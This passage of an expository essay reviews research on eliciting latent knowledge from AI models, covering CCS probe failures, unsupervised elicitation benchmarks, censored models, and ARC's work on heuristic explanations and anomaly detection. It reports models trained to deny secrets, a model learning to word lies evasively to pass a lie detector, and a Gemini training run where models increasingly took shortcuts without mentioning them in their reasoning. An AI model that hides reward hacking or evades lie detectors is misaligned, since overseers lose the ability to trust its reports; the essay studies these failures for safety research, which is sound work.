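The first experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with two simpler methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other method sorts the activations into two clusters. All three methods did well with ordinary prompts.

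Farquhar and colleagues then ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. The simpler methods had learned to detect which word ended the prompt, and so had many of the CCS probes, which detected it with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points, and for CCS the starting point alone determined whether the probe learned the random words.

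Few real datasets contain a distraction that crude, so the next prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. This looks much like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether Alice's word matches the one at the end of the prompt. With a model trained to follow instructions, they got an equally clear result only when Alice repeated herself several times.

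In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her sorting other texts by topic, always correctly except for those about companies, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did relatively well on other topics. Matching words can't explain this result. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer, although the activations still formed separate clusters for companies and other topics.

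Farquhar and colleagues also tried three prompts that a researcher might naturally choose for a set of questions about common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate. If the probes simply detected what the model knew, this instruction shouldn't have mattered. The differences between prompts were less consistent in other models.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. The activations therefore contained the right answers, but the CCS loss did not favor them over a more prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict. PCA doesn't use logical consistency, so the consistency requirement in CCS, which was meant to identify truth, may have contributed little to its success.

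Burns has argued that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect far more, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. They admit that their experiments cover only existing methods, and that a future method might use some property of knowledge besides consistency under negation.

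### Do newer methods do better?

One attempted repair, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average. If one cluster contains the bananas and the other the sheds, the subtraction removes the difference between them. It can't remove a distraction that the clusters don't separate.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a different method, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers also built a task that the method couldn't solve. They asked the model which of two poems was better, but counted a poem as better only if it mentioned the sun. The method failed because the model's judgments of poems don't depend on whether they mention the sun. On another task, where models far outperform people,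 five annotators gave labels that were perfectly consistent but only 60 percent accurate on the test questions.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. It covers methods that use no labels, as well as easy-to-hard generalization, which is close to ARC's baseline strategy: train on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the model or probe will also answer hard ones correctly. Here, a probe learned from simple comparisons of size and then judged tasks such as math problems. Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too favorable to both approaches because their datasets lacked three difficulties that real datasets often have.

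| Difficulty | How the researchers reproduced it | What a good method would do |
|---|---|---|
| Something is more noticeable than truth | They gave one of two math solutions extra punctuation, another tense or a character's approval | Choose the correct solution anyway |
| The training data contain few or no bad examples | They trained on computer commands of which 50, 99 or 100 percent were safe | Rank safe commands above malicious ones |
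| Some questions have no definite answer | They mixed math solutions with political opinions | Be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions |

Every existing method tested did significantly worse on these three datasets than on ones without the difficulties, and none performed reliably well on any of the three. More noticeable distractions lowered performance more, and a character's approval lowered it most among the distractions added to the math problems. When politicians' statements had both a factual rating and a political leaning, most methods found the political leaning, even when the prompt was about the facts.

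A small calculation suggests why unbalanced data are a problem for probes like CCS. Suppose one activation is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and every example ends with the claim that the command is malicious. If half the commands are malicious, the average is 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. If 99 percent are safe, the average is −0.98. Subtracting it gives −0.02 for a safe command and 1.98 for a malicious one, and the activation's variance is about 0.04, compared with 1 in the balanced case. An irrelevant feature that is present in half of the examples keeps all of its variance, so it now stands out more than truth does. If every command is safe, the activation is 0 for every example after subtraction, so a probe can't use it to tell true from false.

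Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains several probes, in the hope that at least one will track the truth. The other combines easy labeled questions with hard unlabeled ones, so that the labels can rule out some distractions. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and larger models could represent truth more prominently or contain more features that compete with it.

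### Models that already withhold answers

Experimenters need models that have learned an answer but don't give it, and at first they trained their own. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the prompt contains the name "Bob". According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes in these models' middle layers often found knowledge that didn't depend on the final answer. Later, researchers trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it.

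These models lie because someone trained them to, and dishonesty with other causes may look different inside a network. Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese models that give false or misleading answers because of censorship. Three simple techniques increased truthful answers most reliably:

- removing the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant;
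- showing the model a few examples in the prompt;
- fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty.

The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Casademunt and Cywiński tested lie detection by asking the censored model to judge its own answers, and it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that needed less compute.

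These results are more encouraging than those for methods that use no labels, but the task is also easier in that the experimenters knew the censored facts. A direct translator, which answers honestly, and a human simulator, which imitates a well-informed person, would therefore give the same answers. The tests show that simple methods can overcome censorship, but they can't distinguish between these two kinds of model.

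### When training hides the evidence

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that rewarding a model for passing a lie detector can make it honest, but can also teach it to word its lies more carefully. The detector caught lies in casual language, foreign languages and verse, but gave much lower scores to some evasive answers and partial truths from a model trained against it. According to the paper, this kind of training is safest when the detector is very accurate and a strong penalty keeps the model close to an honest one.

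Google ran into a related problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. During the run, words associated with these shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. These figures are from Google's longer safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

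To illustrate how these percentages could combine, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the total grew in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in its solutions.

| Shortcuts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, silent shortcuts quadruple, while the ones the model mentions fall by only about 10 percent. The 61 percent drop therefore can't just measure how many shortcuts the model admitted to. Some of the remaining admissions may have been shorter or milder.

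In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. Both findings come from small-scale work, and the first run was not part of any production model. Still, the incident closely fits ARC's "get what you train for", because training reduced the penalized words without reducing the shortcuts.

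"Penalize shortcuts" can describe more than one strategy because it doesn't specify whether the grader can see the model's reasoning. The code specified this, but not in the way Google intended. A program can be exact and still implement a different strategy from the one its developers had in mind.

### How much can a test run decide?

Even if a method had passed all these tests, ARC's breaker could still describe a predictor far stranger than any current model, and the worst-case standard would require the method to work on that predictor too.

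More tests of the same kind wouldn't close this gap, because experimenters have to know the right answers to score a method. Canavan and colleagues withhold the labels during training and use them afterwards for grading, but nobody has such labels for questions that only the model can answer. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the choice of model also limits the evidence, because a method's success means little if a few prompts would have revealed the model's secret, and its failure means little if the model never had the knowledge.

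Harris and colleagues propose training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and telling it which level applies. When they use the model, they would ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The plan resembles the contest reader's series of ever stronger judges, and the breaker can give much the same reply, that the model may learn to satisfy the best evaluator it has met and no better one. Experimenters could train with only weak evaluators and check whether the model satisfies a stronger, held-back one, but they can't run the same check with an ideal evaluator because they don't have one.

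Failures are just as easy to overinterpret. CCS probes with the same loss, data and language model learned different things from different starting points, and changing the prompt made them more accurate. A researcher who had trained only one probe might have concluded that the idea worked, or that it was hopeless. Farquhar and colleagues used 50 starting points, which makes their experiments much more convincing, but they still tested particular probes on particular models.

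Their first theorem applies more widely, to every model and every set of questions. No matter how anyone trains the probe, a low CCS loss by itself is no reason to believe that the probe reports the truth. The theorem doesn't rule out every method that uses consistency. A builder could add another requirement, as Christiano and colleagues hoped to do with consistency checks across many inputs, and the breaker would then need a new argument against that loss.

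## What became of the idea that was too vague to be tested?

In 2021, ARC was most excited about an approach to ELK that nobody could yet write as an algorithm. Christiano and his co-authors had tried penalizing inconsistent answers, but suspected that a bad reporter could always avoid the penalty. Their next idea was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent.

For example, people expect a diamond in the room at minute 10 to usually still be there at minute 11. A predictor that forecasts the video well must contain some structure that produces this pattern. The direct translator's answers follow the pattern because they report that structure, while the human simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for an account that a person would find consistent. A more sophisticated dishonest reporter might pass every check, but the explanation for its success would often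 include its guesses about what the trainers wanted.

A reason, in this sense, is a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and look at the results. A much shorter reason might be that one neuron represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a large weight connects them. Christiano and his co-authors suggested three uses for reasons:

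1. **Prefer simpler reasons.** The translator's consistency should follow from a few local facts about the predictor. The simulator's takes longer to explain, because facts about the predictor explain the video, and the video then explains the answers.
2. **Prefer reasons that depend on the predictor.** If the consistency comes mostly from the reporter's own computation, the reporter may have manufactured it.
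3. **Treat a reason as evidence.** Compare the chance of finding it if the reporter matches human concepts to the right parts of the predictor with the chance of finding it for a random reporter.

In an invented example of the third use, one reporter in a million makes the right match. A certain reason to believe the match is right turns up for half of the reporters that match correctly and for one in 10 million of the others. The ratio of these two rates is 5 million, which turns the initial odds of a million to one against the reporter into odds of about 5 to 1 in its favor. For a human simulator, the ratio should fall to about 1 once someone notices that it searches for consistent answers, because that search would succeed whether or not the match was right.

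### Why nobody could play a round

Christiano and his co-authors admitted that they had no good account of what reasons are or what to do with them. A reason might be a chain of local relationships, a fact about which variables are independent, or a relationship that holds for every input. They also had no procedure for finding a reason, measuring its simplicity, or calculating the two probabilities in the third use.

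The breaker could still describe a human simulator, but couldn't say what its reason would be or how large a penalty it would get. The builder couldn't show that the translator did better, either. Under the contest rules that ARC published soon afterwards, the idea would not have qualified for a prize, because it was broad and had neither an exact version nor a counterexample.

### From reasons to estimates

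ARC nevertheless shifted almost entirely to this approach during 2022, and began by trying to define what counts as an explanation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied how mathematicians make good guesses about things they can't prove. By default, mathematicians estimate how often two events both happen by multiplying the events' probabilities, and they revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

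One of their examples is a small circuit with three input bits. Its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates does, and the default method gives each AND gate a 3/8 chance of outputting 1. Treating the two gates as independent gives

3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 ≈ 47%

But the AND gates share an input, so they often agree, and the circuit outputs 1 for only 2 of the 8 possible input combinations, or 25 percent. An argument based on the shared input should lower the estimate.

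Christiano, Neyman and Xu call a program that does this a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They listed six properties that it should have:

- It estimates a constant correctly.
- Its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates for the parts.
- It can take account of proofs, so a proof that a quantity isn't negative can prevent a negative estimate.
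- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate for their product is the product of its estimates.

The conditions about irrelevance and independence are still informal, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. But people could now look for counterexamples to a proposed estimator. For example, suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose also that A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its estimates add up to 2. The four quantities always add up to 1, so the estimator violates the rule about sums.

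Neyman studied the rules about sums and proofs further, for circuits, in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### Is the diamond safe for the usual reason?

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how such explanations could protect the diamond:

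1. Collect situations in which the diamond looks safe on camera and really is safe.
2. Explain, from the predictor's weights and inputs, why it so often forecasts this picture.
3. When a new plan leads to the same forecast, check whether the same explanation applies.

Normally the picture stays the same because the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does. The usual explanation no longer applies, so the vault's owner should reject the plan.

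A real explanation would combine many mechanisms, and tampering might be a rare one even in carefully chosen data. ARC therefore proposed choosing a number ε larger than the share of safe-looking training cases that tampering accounts for. The algorithm considers every selection of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases. If any of these selections fails to explain a new case, the algorithm flags that case. The table gives invented shares for two sets of training data.

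| Why the diamond looks safe | Many thieves | Few thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 99.5% |
| The vault stops a thief | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Let ε be 1 percent. With many thieves, a selection of mechanisms can leave out tampering and still account for 99.9 percent of the cases, but it can't leave out the vault's defenses. The algorithm therefore flags tampering and accepts a successful defense. With few thieves, the first mechanism accounts for enough cases by itself, so the algorithm flags a successful defense too. Lowering ε to 0.2 percent would fix this, but if the data contained no thieves, no value of ε would work.

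ARC suggested remedying this by adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the vault stops a thief, the safe diamond explains both readings, but a thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each one. ARC set this remedy aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended former ARC researcher David Matolcsi's critique of a later version of the plan. That version relies on the fact that half-finished tampering can leave one camera showing a fake picture and another showing the truth, whereas a half-finished defense might lose the diamond but the cameras would still agree. The counterexample is a thief who also attacks the cameras. If the vault honestly protects all of them, removing half of its actions lets the thief fake half of the pictures, so the vault appears to have tampered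 with the cameras itself. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

Matolcsi worried more that nobody knew what the planned algorithms would look like. In an overview for ARC in June 2026, Michael Winer wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it was mostly on hold. Other researchers have built anomaly detectors without a definition from ARC, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) found none that worked across all the models and tasks it tested.

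### A conjecture that someone could refute

The plan assumes that surprising behavior has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar belief about mathematics, that anything that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason, the no-coincidence principle. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) describes three attempts to state the idea precisely for circuits.

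| Type of circuit | The apparent coincidence | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| n bits in, one bit out | It always outputs 1 | Many random circuits do this, and a few test runs can reveal it without any explanation |
| 2n bits in, n bits out | It never outputs all zeros | Random circuits still don't behave like random functions |
| 3n bits in, 3n bits out, reversible | No input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros | ARC knew of no flaw |

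A reversible circuit gives a different output for every input. If the circuit takes 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,024 such inputs, and the chance that it has none is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445. A circuit with none almost certainly has some structure that prevents them.

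The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is an efficient checker V, which takes a circuit C and a text π, such that:

- for every circuit C with no matches, some reasonably short π makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

Here "efficient" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some power of the circuit's size.

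The conjecture also needs a careful definition of a "random" circuit. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates turns all zeros into all zeros. A reader noticed that if random circuits contained only these gates, the conjecture would be trivially true, because the checker could ignore the explanation, run the circuit on all zeros, and accept if the output didn't end in n zeros. ARC avoids this by defining random circuits so that each gate is picked from all 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

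Unlike the 2021 idea, this conjecture is definite enough to be false, but it may be very hard to settle. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has no matches purely by chance. AI systems, which have recently settled many open problems, might find a promising checker, but they couldn't find a proof if none exists.

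A refutation would also show that either NP ≠ coNP or random circuits without matches are common. If NP = coNP, then whenever a circuit never does some easily checked thing, there is a short proof of this. The checker could ask for that proof, so the conjecture would be true as long as few random circuits lack matches. If such circuits turned out to be common, Hilton thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture, because having no matches would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

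ARC has announced neither a proof nor a refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with an additional assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes replacing the circuits with random neural networks. It proves that wide networks give nearly independent outputs only if the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4 on these inputs, so it meets this condition only after that average is subtracted.

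### Competing with sampling

ARC's main goal since 2025 has been to estimate a network's average output at least as well as someone could by running it on random inputs. The network might include a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe, so that its average output is the probability of one. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the first statement of this goal required an estimator that does three things when someone gives it a short explanation of the network:

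1. It takes no longer than sampling.
2. It is at least as accurate.
3. It is "mechanistic".

ARC noticed that an explanation could satisfy this version by stating the answer. The repaired version gives the network a second input, the context, and requires estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts, because a short explanation can't list the answer for every context.

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that the estimator must not assume that unchecked inputs resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, unless the explanation gave it a reason to expect more. The missing definition matters a great deal because ordinary sampling already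 satisfies the first two requirements.

For particular kinds of network, researchers can avoid the word and prove theorems about a specific algorithm. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates how averages, variances and more complicated correlations change from layer to layer, without ever running an input through the network.

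For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes about n/ε² steps when ε is no larger than about 1/n. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring constant factors, the algorithm takes a billion steps and sampling takes a trillion. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. ARC has since launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve on these algorithms.

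These networks have random weights, so they haven't learned anything that a reporter could reveal. Training makes the problem harder. By late 2025 ARC had made substantial but incomplete progress on networks with a single hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained.

A worst-case argument has also changed how ARC hopes to find explanations. If a finished network could be scrambled as thoroughly as the obfuscated human simulator from the prize contest, studying its weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It would allow about as much computation for the explanation as for the training, roughly doubling the total computation.

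### Did the precision rule help?

If ARC had used the rule to decide what to work on, it would have dropped the "reasons" idea in 2021 and lost the work that has produced a theorem, an exact conjecture and algorithms that beat sampling. This is a good reason not to use the rule to reject ideas early, especially when, as here, no counterexample shows that the idea fails.

But ARC didn't use the rule that way. It kept the idea, named the missing definitions and spent years looking for them. In 2022 it was devoting about a third of its research to defining explanations and another third to using them for anomaly detection. The later attempts at exact statements also failed. A few test runs defeated one version of the no-coincidence conjecture, and an explanation that simply stated the answer defeated the first version of the sampling goal. ARC could repair both because it could see exactly what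 had gone wrong.

I think the second reading fits this history better, though the history doesn't show that the rule caused the progress. ARC was already excited about reasons and might have looked for the same definitions without the game. The work also became more precise partly because it moved to easier questions. Estimating the average output of a random network is a much better-defined problem than deciding whether a reporter is honest, but it is also far from ELK.

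In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its work as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding them for neural networks is practical, to which he gives less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Because ARC's bet is now specific and falsifiable, he thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

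He still believes that explanations could help define better loss functions, which was the original purpose of examining reasons. But ARC hasn't spent much time on that recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. The builder therefore still has no loss function for which the breaker could look for a counterexample.
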